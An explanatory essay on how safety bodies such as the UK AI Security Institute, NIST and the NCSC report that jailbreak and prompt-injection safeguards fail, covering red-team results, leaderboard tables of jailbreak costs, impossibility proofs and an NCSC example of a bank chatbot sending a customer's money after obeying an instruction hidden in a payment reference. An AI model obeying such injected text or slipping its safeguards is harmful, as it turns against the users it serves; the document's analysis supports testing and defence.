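# How public safety bodies say that technical safeguards do not yet work

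## What a public warning about a failing safeguard contains

A safeguard is a technical measure meant to prevent harm, such as a fire barrier in a power station, a scanning machine at an airport, or the training that makes a chatbot refuse to help with a weapon. Most people who rely on safeguards cannot check them, so they depend on government institutes, standards bodies and regulators to do it. When one of these bodies finds that a safeguard fails, that nobody has shown it to work, or that it will always have weaknesses, it has to decide what to tell the public. Candour means stating the finding openly. False assurance is a statement, or a silence, that leads people to rely on a safeguard more than the evidence allows.

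In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a summary of two years of testing. The report states plainly, "We've found universal jailbreaks for every system we've tested." A jailbreak is an attack that gets a model to give answers its maker has forbidden, and a universal jailbreak is a single method that works across many categories of harmful request.

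AISI reported in its warning that its red team (testers who attack a system on its owner's or a government's behalf) got past the protections every time, on more than one topic. It added that the answers the team extracted were almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

The line doesn't show how hard the safeguards were to bypass. An expert needed ten minutes for one system and over seven hours for another released six months later, and the same nine words cover both. Readers also can't tell which companies made the weaker models, whether criminals have managed the same thing, or whether anybody was harmed. AISI cautioned that getting a model to comply may not indicate risk, because the answer can be wrong, or useless to a novice. The government's press release on the same findings, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture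 yet*, had a different tone. The government wrote that every system "remains vulnerable to some form of bypass" and, in the same sentence, that "huge strides are being made". Both versions fit the evidence, but they would leave readers with different ideas of how worried to be.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

"The safeguard doesn't work" can mean at least four things, and they call for different responses.

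Such a warning can mean that the safeguard is untested, or that the tests so far are too limited to rely on. In January 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a guide to attacks on AI systems. Apostol Vassilev, a NIST computer scientist who co-wrote the guide, said in NIST's announcement that the available defences "currently lack robust assurances that they fully mitigate the risks". He was describing a lack of proof, so any particular defence might have been good or useless, and a buyer had no reliable way of knowing which.

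AISI's statement about jailbreaks is stronger because it reports that safeguards failed in tests. But a test result applies to particular systems, attackers and dates, and AISI's covers models released up to October 2025. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had withstood every attack it ran, while two others had not. Repeating "every system" in late 2026 without the date therefore overstates what AISI found. It would also be an overstatement to say that the two newer models can't be jailbroken. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for them below an estimated cost of $14,000, but an attacker with more money or a better idea might still find one.

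Some safeguards work partly. One technique is to leave dangerous material out of a model's training data. AISI tested this on open-weight protein models, which are biological AI models that anyone can download and modify. In October 2026, it reported that the filtering was effective and selective but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning", meaning further training by whoever has the model. Ten months earlier, AISI had written about AI systems more generally that it was still unclear how well such filtering would work in practice. The later evidence showed that it was partly effective for at least one kind of model. Readers who aren't told both the benefit and the limitation may discard a useful technique or rely on it too much.

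The claim that a safeguard can never be complete has to rest on argument, because no amount of testing could establish it. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) proves that no finite set of guardrails holds against every possible hostile prompt. The proof adapts Kurt Gödel's theorem that no finite set of rules can prove every true statement of mathematics. NIST announced the proof in June 2026.

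*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves a related limit on guard programs, which read a language model's output before the user does. Suppose the model can produce any finite string of text, and call a guard perfect if it blocks everything the policy forbids and passes everything the policy permits. A computable perfect guard exists if and only if some algorithm can decide, for any output, whether it violates the policy. (One direction is easy to see, because a perfect guard would itself be that algorithm.) A guard can perfectly enforce a rule against ever printing one particular password, for example. For some other policies no such algorithm exists. A guard could then block everything forbidden by blocking all output, but better engineering could not make it also pass everything permitted.

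The theorem counts a guard as imperfect whether it fails once in a billion outputs or every other time, so it does not give an error rate. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* states explicitly that the result does not show guardrails to be ineffective. A headline writer could easily turn "never complete" into "does not work", which is a separate claim.

The people running a system can respond to a failed test by repairing the safeguard and testing it again. But if no repair can ever be complete, they have to plan for the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all available safeguards are in place.

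### Five questions to put to any warning

The same five questions work for a chatbot, an airport scanner or a fire barrier:

1. What does the body claim? (Which of the four claims, and about which systems?)
2. How did it measure that?
3. Whom is it addressing?
4. What does it tell them to do?
5. What does it withhold?

One example is *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a blog post published by the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on 8 December 2025 and written by David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research. Prompt injection is text placed in a language model's input that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. David C claims that this weakness may never be fully mitigated and will remain a residual risk. He offers this as a judgement rather than a proof, and he gives no measurements. He argues from how the models are built: they predict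 the next fragment of text and have no inherent way of separating instructions from data. The post's stated audience is cyber security professionals, and its advice includes limiting what the system can do, keeping logs, and distrusting any product that claims to "stop" the problem. If they cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool. He names no vulnerable product, and the weakness had been public since 2022, so he had little to withhold.

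AISI's line about jailbreaks rests on tests, whereas David C had only an argument. AISI wrote for governments, industry and the public together, but the chapter containing the line gives no instruction that an ordinary chatbot user could follow. AISI also left the models unnamed, explaining that it wanted to show trends and not to compare developers, and withheld details of its high-risk evaluation tasks to prevent misuse. Withholding those details protects the public from attackers, but not naming the models, whatever its merits, means customers cannot avoid the one that was jailbroken in ten minutes.

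### Testers, standards bodies and regulators

It also matters who is issuing the warning, because these bodies have very different powers.

AISI is a testing body within the Cabinet Office whose mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It examines models before and after release, but only with the companies' permission. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that it has no legal power to make a company share a model. It also does not certify anything. The trade association techUK (2024) noted that AISI did not intend its evaluations to label systems "safe" or "unsafe", and that developers still decide whether to release a system.

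The American tester is NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026. It too works through voluntary agreements with developers, and it leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyber attacks and chemical weapons. It also has a duty that is odd for a testing body, to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

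NIST, the parent body, sets standards. The Standards Portal's *U.S. Standards System* describes it as a non-regulatory agency and the national measurement institute of the United States. It can recommend good practice, but people choose whether to follow it. NIST calls its guidelines on attacks against AI voluntary and aims them mainly at those who design, develop, deploy, evaluate and govern AI systems.

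The NCSC is harder to classify. It is part of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and *What we do* describes it as the national technical authority for cyber security, whose main services are guidance and help during incidents. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, says the NCSC also provides early warnings and alerts but has no regulatory function under the country's main data protection law.

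The *Joint statement from Ofcom and the National Cyber Security Centre*, issued while a telecoms security bill was before Parliament, illustrates the difference between a regulator, which can compel companies to act, and a technical adviser. Ofcom, the communications regulator, would monitor and assess telecoms companies and enforce the rules on them. The NCSC would supply expertise and have "no formal role" in the regulatory procedures.

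Britain has no equivalent of Ofcom for the most advanced AI models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report from November, lists a lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment among ten gaps in the country's arrangements. The committee adds that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, or action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. The government had said a month earlier, in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), that it would examine stronger legal protections and ways of reporting serious incidents and near misses, with details to follow.

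Unlike a regulator, which can attach an order to its warning, a testing body such as AISI has little beyond the warning itself. Publication is a large part of the pressure AISI can apply, but AISI also depends on the companies it criticises for continued access to their models. This dependence has not necessarily softened what AISI wrote, but it is relevant when a chart doesn't name the models.

### The dilemma, and what trust has to do with it

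Officials have respectable reasons to keep quiet about a failing safeguard. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argues that AI will not spread through the economy unless people trust it, and that recent incidents have already damaged that trust. On this view, every official admission damages it further. People may also overreact. A clinic that reads "every system" might drop a tool that was helping its patients, or a company might stop paying for a filter that works most of the time. Attackers can also read government reports.

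The harm from reassurance tends to come later. People who believe that a safeguard works have little reason to take other precautions, so they are exposed when it fails. If they then learn that officials knew it didn't work, or had never checked, they may discount the next official statement too, even if it is true. Researchers have run experiments to test some of these predictions about how officials and the public behave.

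Supporters of candour often appeal to the same goal as its critics, which is building trust. The UK government's factsheet *AI Security Institute* (2025) gives this as one reason for publishing the institute's findings. In *What we don't understand about trust* (2013), the philosopher Onora O'Neill called the aim of having more trust "a stupid aim". Trust is something people give, while trustworthiness is a quality that a person, an institution or a machine has or lacks. A sensible person wants the two to match, with trust and mistrust each placed where they are deserved. O'Neill still considers trust important, and her *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002) begins with Confucius's advice that a ruler should give up weapons and then food before giving up trust. She objects to seeking more trust without asking whether it is deserved.

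By O'Neill's standard, a warning that lowers trust has not necessarily gone wrong. Suppose trust in airport scanners falls after officials admit that the machines miss weapons. If the admission was accurate, the public has corrected a mistake. The warning does harm if it leads people to stop relying on something that deserved their reliance, such as a partial safeguard that stops most attacks. A poll of general trust can't distinguish these outcomes, because it would record a loss in both cases.

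In *The quest for trustworthiness*, O'Neill (2009) asks how inexpert patients, citizens or customers can judge experts in medicine and science, who have most of the knowledge and power. The same difficulty applies to AISI's findings, since hardly anyone who reads them could repeat its tests. Lay readers can still check whether AISI explained how it measured and whether it admitted to leaving things out. These are weak evidence of trustworthiness, but much better evidence than a confident tone.

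The risk that a warning helps attackers is an information hazard, which Bostrom (2011) defined in *Information Hazards* as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Several of his subtypes fit warnings about safeguards. A working jailbreak printed in full would be a data hazard, because the harm comes from the specific details. The news that a jailbreak exists is closer to an idea hazard, since proof that something is possible can encourage others to attempt it. Pointing to a known weakness is an attention hazard, because it saves an adversary the trouble of searching. AISI accepted some of this last risk when it reported, without publishing the methods, that jailbreaks are often much easier to find outside biological misuse, the category that companies defend most heavily.

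The term "information hazard" is easy to abuse. Bostrom catalogued these hazards without estimating how common or serious they are or weighing them against the benefits of openness. He also set aside the harm that false information does, so his catalogue doesn't cover false assurance. Calling a test result an information hazard only identifies one possible harm from publishing it. How much attackers gain from published weaknesses is a factual question, and software security has a long record on it. Secrecy can also backfire. Bostrom notes that an adversary who catches someone hiding an idea may conclude that it is valuable. His example of failed censorship is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

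## UK AI Security Institute: every system tested could be bypassed

For its first two years, AISI shared its test results mainly inside government and with AI companies. *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, an AISI blog post, says the institute began publishing them because AI was advancing so quickly that the public needed accessible data about it. AISI wrote the report and the blog post, and the government issued a press release and the *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) on 18 December 2025. Only three of these four official accounts of the research mention that every system tested could be bypassed.

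### How AISI measured the failures

AISI's red team records how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. The team found one every time, so the time it took is more informative than whether it succeeded.

The best-known number in the report, a 40-fold rise in expert effort, comes from a single comparison between the ten-minute jailbreak and the seven-hour one. AISI tested both models with requests about biological misuse. The earlier model could be jailbroken through a weakness that was already public, but the expert had to develop a new attack for the later one.

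That is real progress, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts did. But the figure measures only the work of finding an attack. Once found, the two attacks worked about equally well. The figure also comes from two models and one category of request, biology, which is among those that companies defend hardest. Anyone who applies "40 times better" to another company's model, or to the same model on other topics, will expect too much.

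In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) put the time needed for a jailbreak at five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content, a thirtyfold gap. AISI found a gap of this kind within one model, so two kinds of request to the same product can differ in jailbreak time nearly as much as the two models in the famous comparison. The model answered some harmful requests without a jailbreak.

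Davies reported that open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Developers can't fix a copy of an open-weight model that is already on somebody else's computer, and whoever holds the copy can switch off any monitoring around it.

AISI found almost no relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attacks. It compared models' scores on a standard test of ability with how often attacks on them succeeded in a public competition, and differences in ability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). AISI concluded that the strength of a safeguard depended mostly on how much effort the company had put into building and testing it.

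AISI still thinks safeguards are worth having. The cost of building a model with a given ability falls quickly, so someone will eventually offer a dangerous one without safeguards. Strong safeguards on the leading models can delay the point at which misuse becomes cheap and easy. AISI calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", which governments can use to prepare. This is arguably the most useful idea in the chapter for an ordinary reader, because it explains how a safeguard that fails every test can still do some good. None of the three shorter accounts includes it.

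### Four accounts of one finding

| Document | Did every system fail? | The 40-fold figure | Limits on the progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's full report | Yes, to universal jailbreaks | Two models, biological misuse | Much less progress for some systems, other categories and open-weight models |
| UK AI Security Institute's blog post | Yes, to universal jailbreaks | Two models, biological misuse | "This progress is not universal" |
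| UK government's press release | Yes, to "some form of bypass" | An improvement "between model generations" | Protection "still varies across companies" |
| UK government's factsheet | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The blog post is a fair summary. AISI kept the word "universal", specified that the 40-fold figure was for biology, and included the warning that a model's compliance may not indicate real risk.

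The UK government's press release made the failure sound smaller and the progress broader. "Some form of bypass" could describe a trick that works once, on one question, but AISI had found attacks that worked reliably across many questions. "Between model generations" suggests that each new generation is better protected than the last. AISI had compared two models, without disclosing whether the same company made both, and it wrote in the same chapter that progress elsewhere was "much more limited". The government also dropped the reference to biology, so readers would naturally apply the 40-fold figure to safeguards in general. It did rightly note that these were controlled tests and that the report did not assess real-world risks.

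The factsheet is the weakest of the four. The UK government promised the public an "authoritative picture of what frontier AI systems can and cannot currently do". The factsheet says that AISI looks for weaknesses in safeguards and helps companies strengthen them, but not that AISI had found a way past the safeguards every time. Nothing in it is untrue, but someone who read only the factsheet could reasonably assume that the testers find occasional faults and the companies fix them, and would be falsely reassured.

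The UK AI Security Institute also shortened its own finding. A week after the report came out, it published a list of its achievements for the year, in which it summarised this part of the research as "improving safeguards".

### Opposite headlines

Safeguards had improved but were still vulnerable, and news coverage differed in which finding it stressed. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* and CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance* led with the progress. MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025) put the weakness in the headline, and UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) included both. Werner's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards* (2025), the most pessimistic version, appeared eight days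 later on the news page of BABL AI, a firm that sells AI audits.

The wording of these stories suggests where the optimistic ones came from, though a handful of stories is not a survey of the coverage. Computer Weekly attributed the phrase "huge strides" to AISI, but it came from the government's press release. AISI had written of "significant progress" in the safeguards of "certain AI systems". Computer Weekly also reported that the time needed had risen "across multiple model generations", although the comparison was between two models.

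Werner stayed closer to the full report, and mentioned both the universal jailbreaks and the weaker protection outside biology. But the headline's claim that capabilities are advancing faster than safeguards is not established, because AISI did not measure both on a common scale. Its capability figure is a trend across many models, while its safeguard figure compares only two. If taken at face value, the figures would even suggest that safeguards were improving faster. AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks a model can complete was doubling about every eight months, whereas the 40-fold rise in six months for safeguards is a doubling roughly every five weeks.

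The UK government had already expressed a similar concern when it set up the institute in 2023, writing in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* that "our ability to develop powerful systems outpaces our ability to make them safe". The ministers' press release two years later has no sentence as blunt.

### Findings without recommendations

AISI's report came a month after the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), which covers technical safeguards and risk management. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report. A panel with representatives of 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD advises him, but gives only technical feedback. Neither the panel nor the report endorses any policy or regulatory approach.

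This rule lets governments that disagree about whether to regulate AI still advise on one description of what safeguards can and can't do, and it gives readers less reason to suspect that somebody shaped the description to support a law. The drawback is that a finding about a weak safeguard comes with no official view of what to do about it. One government could respond by restricting a model's use and another by doing nothing, and both could cite the same text.

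The UK government wrote that AISI's report, too, was not meant to make policy recommendations. The law firm CMS nevertheless told its clients that the report concludes by recommending that organisations buy AI on the basis of test evidence, resistance to jailbreaks and sound governance. The advice is sensible, but AISI's conclusion doesn't contain it, and CMS's clients may wrongly believe that it comes from a government testing body.

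### What "every system tested" can support

"Every" refers only to the systems AISI tested for this finding, and AISI did not publish how many there were. How well the finding supports a claim about all AI systems depends on that number. AISI had studied more than 30 systems in all, but it ran different tests on different ones, so the figure of 30 in the following example is illustrative.

If AISI picked 30 systems at random, and a share *p* of all comparable systems would resist its testers, the chance that none of the 30 resists would be (1 − *p*)³⁰. If *p* is 5%, that chance is about 21%, so 30 failures in a row would be unsurprising. If *p* is 10%, the chance drops to about 4%. The usual cut-off is 5%, and solving (1 − *p*)³⁰ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 9.5%. So even after 30 failures out of 30, almost one in ten comparable systems could still be able to resist. Dividing three by the number of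 tests gives roughly this upper limit. With only ten systems tested, the limit would be about 26%.

The real uncertainty is larger because AISI did not choose models at random. It concentrated on the leading models and needed the companies' cooperation. Companies that invite testers in may well take safeguards more seriously than those that don't, so the untested systems could be worse. Models from the same company may also share defences, so 30 models may provide fewer than 30 independent pieces of evidence. AISI also sometimes tested a version of a model with different safeguards from the public version.

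The finding still holds for the systems that AISI did test. One reliable bypass is enough to prove that a particular model version has a weakness, whatever happened with the other 29. Finding no bypass is much harder to interpret, because the safeguard may be strong or the testers may have lacked the time, the skill or the right idea.

### Later tests

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes FAR.AI's July 2026 test in full. FAR.AI ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 guided by experts, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. It called an attack universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one area. The costs below are FAR.AI's estimates of what an attacker would spend to find a universal attack using random search with FAR.AI's tools.

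| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

Expert guidance raised the share of attacks on Grok 4.5 that were universal from about 6%, for random attacks, to 77%. A safeguard's measured strength therefore depends partly on who attacks it, and this applies to the two zeros as well.

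Timm and colleagues also found that safeguards do not always improve "between model generations". Experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biological requests in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but in the other four areas they found at least as many in the newer model as in the older one. A company can improve safeguards in the area that worries people most while those in other areas stay the same or get worse.

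The two zeros come from testing 1,000 random attacks out of more than 100 million possible in FAR.AI's toolkit. If those 1,000 were a simple random sample, finding no universal jailbreak among them would put the share that work at no more than about 0.3%, by the same arithmetic as before, but that could still be 300,000 attacks. The true number may be zero, and encouragingly, the expert-guided attacks found nothing either. But the random test alone can't distinguish a model with no weaknesses of this kind from one with many thousands of rare ones.

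FAR.AI also excluded attack methods that adjust to the target's responses, because these are often more complex and expensive. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI cautioned that its result was "not a certificate of safety".

Other testers have bypassed models that withstood the July tests. When AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the spring, its experts found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports* adds that the work took six hours, and that a configuration problem then prevented AISI from verifying OpenAI's repair. In July, Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak in the same model, which could mean that the repair worked or that their attacks were less ingenious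 than AISI's.

Testers reached opposite results on GPT-5.6 Sol. The news site Forkast reported that AISI had found universal jailbreaks in it that supported long hacking tasks. Penligent, a security vendor, wrote that AISI had found such jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, that OpenAI had dealt with the specific attacks, and that AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) came out on 9 July. On 29 July, FAR.AI published results in which the model withstood every attack tried. AISI's and FAR.AI's findings can both be correct, since the testers used different attacks and may have faced different versions of the safeguards.

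The two Anthropic models that withstood FAR.AI's attacks, Claude Fable 5 and its predecessor Opus 4.8, had done worse in an earlier test. In June, Franco (2026), of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, ran hundreds of thousands of automated attempts against them, covering 7,826 harmful aims, and had three AI judges re-check every apparent success. Franco concluded that even the best-tested models "remain reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure". This is compatible with FAR.AI's scores of zero, because a model can comply with many individual harmful requests even if no single attack works on three quarters of the requests in a category.

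Two of the models that passed FAR.AI's test, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, failed when AISI's experts examined them. This supports AISI's message that every system it tested could be bypassed, rather than the more comforting reading of the leaderboard.

A test of resistance alone also doesn't show how much a safeguard hinders legitimate users. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score from FAR.AI but be useless. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models, and admitted that they can get in the way of harmless users. On 1 December 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched an index that tries to measure how well a model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The firm's *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines four public evaluations with its own test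 of refusals under attack.

### Unnamed models and voluntary access

FAR.AI named its weakest performers and put a price on each. In December 2025 AISI named no systems, although its testers knew which were easiest to bypass. It wrote that some very recent systems fell to "basic and widely accessible jailbreaks" while others took specialists many hours. Journalists had to guess which models AISI had tested. A story carried by the news aggregator Briefly, *Third of UK citizens have used AI for emotional support, research reveals*, described them as "thought to include" those of OpenAI, Google and Meta.

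One explanation is that AISI can't risk offending the companies because it can't insist on access to their systems. A company that expects public embarrassment can decline the next test. That would be a serious loss, because testing before release lets a company fix weaknesses before anybody can exploit them. AISI is still building these relationships, and in May 2026 it announced a partnership with Microsoft that includes safeguard testing. A body in this position can keep its partners happy without writing anything false, by averaging the results, removing the labels and emphasising the trend, all of which are easy to defend on other grounds.

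AISI would have reasons not to name models even if it had a legal right of access to them. Naming a model whose safeguards can be bypassed in ten minutes would direct attackers to it, at least until its maker fixed it. A company could also lose customers over a government body's verdict when it might not over a nonprofit's, so officials have reason to be sure of their comparison before they publish it.

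The GPT-5.5 results are evidence against the suspicion that AISI stays quiet because it depends on AI companies. AISI named the model and OpenAI, reported that the safeguards had failed on every request tried, and disclosed that it had been unable to confirm the fix. OpenAI evidently tolerated this candour and went on working with AISI, which tested GPT-5.6 a few months later.

But a report on one model doesn't show customers how it compares with its rivals, which they would need to know in order to choose. A public comparison might also do the most to improve safeguards. If the differences come down mainly to effort, as AISI concluded, a company at the bottom of a public ranking could climb it by spending more. FAR.AI made the same argument when it launched its leaderboard, writing that every weakness it had found belonged to a known class of attack for which defences already existed. With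 an anonymous chart, readers can't tell a company that neglected its safeguards from one that spent a year building them.

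## NIST and the National Cyber Security Centre: no complete fix for attacks on language models

AISI concluded that companies get stronger safeguards mainly by putting more effort into them, but this leaves open whether any amount of effort would be enough. Between 2023 and 2026, NIST and the NCSC both moved from saying that no complete defence existed yet towards saying that there may never be one. Anyone buying or building an AI system therefore has less reason to wait for a fix and more reason to plan around the weakness.

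### NIST's wording, from "as yet" to "always"

When NIST announced its guide to attacks on AI in January 2024, it wrote that no foolproof defence existed "as yet", and told developers and users to be wary of anyone who claimed otherwise. Vassilev said more bluntly that there were unsolved theoretical problems with securing AI, and added, "If anyone says differently, they are selling snake oil." The warning is unusually plain for a standards body, and it gives people who know nothing about the technology a reason to distrust any vendor who promises complete protection.

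The wording still did not rule out a fix. Vassilev said that NIST was encouraging researchers to develop better defences. One of the obstacles NIST named was that the datasets used to train AI are far too large for people to monitor and filter, a practical problem that better tools might solve.

The March 2025 edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) had many more defences to assess, and it gave the limitations of each. Its co-authors included staff of AISI and its American counterpart. Filters that inspect a model's input and output add some protection, but attackers can target the filters too, and a filter may fail on the same inputs as the model it protects. Developers can try to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but researchers have extracted knowledge that had supposedly been removed. Testing before release can miss flaws that someone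 with more time or luck would find. For prompt injection, the guide advised designing systems on the assumption that attacks are possible whenever a model reads material from untrusted sources.

Vassilev and colleagues wrote mostly about "current" defences, which leaves open whether later ones will work, but they also cited research on permanent limits. According to one result, if a model has any chance of behaving in some unwanted way, then some prompt will trigger that behaviour. Training that makes the behaviour rarer without eliminating it would therefore leave the model open to attack. They still saw value in testing, because it can make an attack too difficult for most would-be attackers, but warned that organisations trusting a model with high-stakes work may need more than testing. They left organisations to decide how much risk to accept, because that depends on the use.

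In June 2026, when it announced Vassilev's proof, NIST stopped describing the failure of technical safeguards as temporary. According to NIST, the proof shows that every finite set of guardrails can be defeated by at least one prompt.

Vassilev claims that for every set of guardrails, there is some prompt that defeats it. Vassilev does not claim that a single prompt defeats every set, which would be much worse news. A developer who discovers a successful prompt can add a rule that blocks it, but the claim then applies to the enlarged set of rules, which some other prompt must defeat, and so on without end. This is why NIST recommended abandoning what it called a "one and done" model of security.

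### What the proof establishes

Vassilev adapted a version of Gödel's theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, which is about the length of computer programs. A very short program can print the letter "a" a million times, but for some texts no program much shorter than the text itself will do. The proof goes as follows:

1. Choose a large number *n*, and consider the claim "every program that prints the prompt *x* is longer than *n*". There are infinitely many forbidden prompts but only finitely many programs of length *n* or less, so the claim is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
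2. Suppose that a checker could verify the claim for one of them. Somebody could then write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts one, and prints the prompt in question.
3. Apart from a fixed part, this program only has to contain the number *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits. For large *n* the program is therefore much shorter than *n*.
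4. A short program would then have printed a prompt that no short program can print. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the claim, even where it is true.

The usual summary, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt, goes further than the theorem. The checker cannot verify a truth about how far a program can compress the prompt, but a filter doesn't need that information to block the prompt. The search in step 2 also assumes that a program can list all forbidden prompts up to any given length, and such a program would be a perfect filter, since it could block only the prompts on its list. A single rule that refuses every request is also a finite set of guardrails that no prompt can defeat, so the summary must at least require that the system stay useful. The published argument therefore has a gap between the theorem and the conclusion about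 jailbreaks.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* makes a sounder argument, because a guard that blocks everything doesn't meet its definition of a perfect guard. It also includes a qualification that matters for real products. If a model's outputs have a maximum length, a perfect guard does exist in principle, because a finite list could classify every possible output. Vassilev offers a second theorem for real systems, which limit the length of prompts, but a finite list could cover all of those prompts too.

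Nobody could list every possible prompt. The 26 letters and the space alone can form about 10¹⁴³ prompts of 100 characters, and modern systems accept prompts many thousands of times longer. Vassilev points out that the Earth doesn't have the resources to test them all. So for the systems people use, "never" is better understood as a judgement about what is practical than as a law of logic.

### What it costs to find the prompt

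Proving that a successful prompt exists does not show how hard it is to find. If each attempt costs an attacker *c* and a share *q* of attempts succeed, the attacker needs 1/*q* attempts on average, so a success costs about *c*/*q*. At one cent per attempt, a system that fails one time in a thousand costs about $10 to break, while one that fails one time in a billion costs about $10 million, even though a successful prompt exists for both.

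NIST's Vassilev recommended that red teams search constantly for new attacks, that developers update the guardrails against what they find, and that organisations prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly "when, not if" an attack succeeds. He wants finding a new attack to take more resources than attackers have. He compared this to zero-day exploits in ordinary software, which attack flaws that only the attacker knows about and have often taken the resources of a nation state to find.

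He did not estimate how close any AI system is to that state. FAR.AI's estimate of $58 for the weakest model it tested suggests that the industry as a whole has not reached it. After one attacker spends $10 million to find a prompt, others can copy it for free, and Vassilev warned that attackers soon reuse a weakness from one company's system on other systems that share it. A developer therefore has to compare the cost of finding an attack with its value to everyone who might use it, and release the update before the copies spread.

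In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that there are language models for which no efficient filter can tell hostile prompts from harmless ones, even though the hostile prompts are easy to construct. Adding such a filter to one of these models would not make attacks too difficult to attempt. They showed only that such models can exist, and did not establish whether any commercial model is one of them.

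Readers can easily miss the economic part of NIST's message, which is that defenders should aim to raise attackers' costs. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* explained this goal, but its headline conveyed only that defence fails. The article cited as evidence a Stanford finding that fine-tuning attacks bypassed the guardrails of Claude Haiku in 72% of cases and those of GPT-4o in 57%. However, fine-tuning changes the model itself, whereas Vassilev's argument is about prompts.

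### "No recipe for attackers"

NIST said that the proof does not show attackers how to build new exploits. This is correct, because the argument works by contradiction and never constructs a hostile prompt. Attackers also already had evidence that such prompts exist, since AISI had reported bypassing every system it tested. The drawback, which Vassilev acknowledged, is that the proof offers defenders no explicit guidance on which rules to add.

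The assurance covers only the proof, not everything NIST has published on the subject. Vassilev's article describes several families of known attacks to illustrate its point, and Vassilev and colleagues catalogued many more, with references to the original research. There is a good case for that catalogue, because the techniques were already public and developers can't test against attacks they don't know about. The proof needed less defending than the catalogue, but NIST mentions only the absence of a recipe in its announcement and doesn't explain why publishing the known attacks was justified.

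### The NCSC's comparison with database attacks

In August 2023 David C of the NCSC wrote in *Exercise caution when building off LLMs* that prompt injection "may simply be an inherent issue" with language models and that there were no surefire mitigations "as yet". He imagined a bank whose chatbot can answer questions and move money. An attacker sends a customer a payment with an instruction hidden in the reference field. When the customer asks the chatbot about this month's spending, it reads the reference, follows the instruction and sends the customer's money to the attacker. David C advised organisations to treat language models like beta software, which is still being tested, and perhaps not to let them make transactions for customers.

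On the same day, his colleague Martin R wrote in *Thinking about the security of AI systems* that "at present" no failsafe measure would remove the risk. He suggested putting a system of fixed rules on top of the model to block damaging actions, even if an attacker gets the model to attempt them.

In December 2025 David C returned to the subject because he had noticed that security professionals mistakenly assumed prompt injection was like SQL injection, a nearly 30-year-old database attack that programmers know how to prevent.

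SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. Suppose a library's website pastes whatever a visitor types in the "book title" box into an SQL command. If a visitor types part of a command instead of a title, the database may carry it out. A parameterised query prevents this. The website sends the database a command with a blank for the title and supplies the title separately, so the database treats whatever is in the blank as a title, even if it looks like a command.

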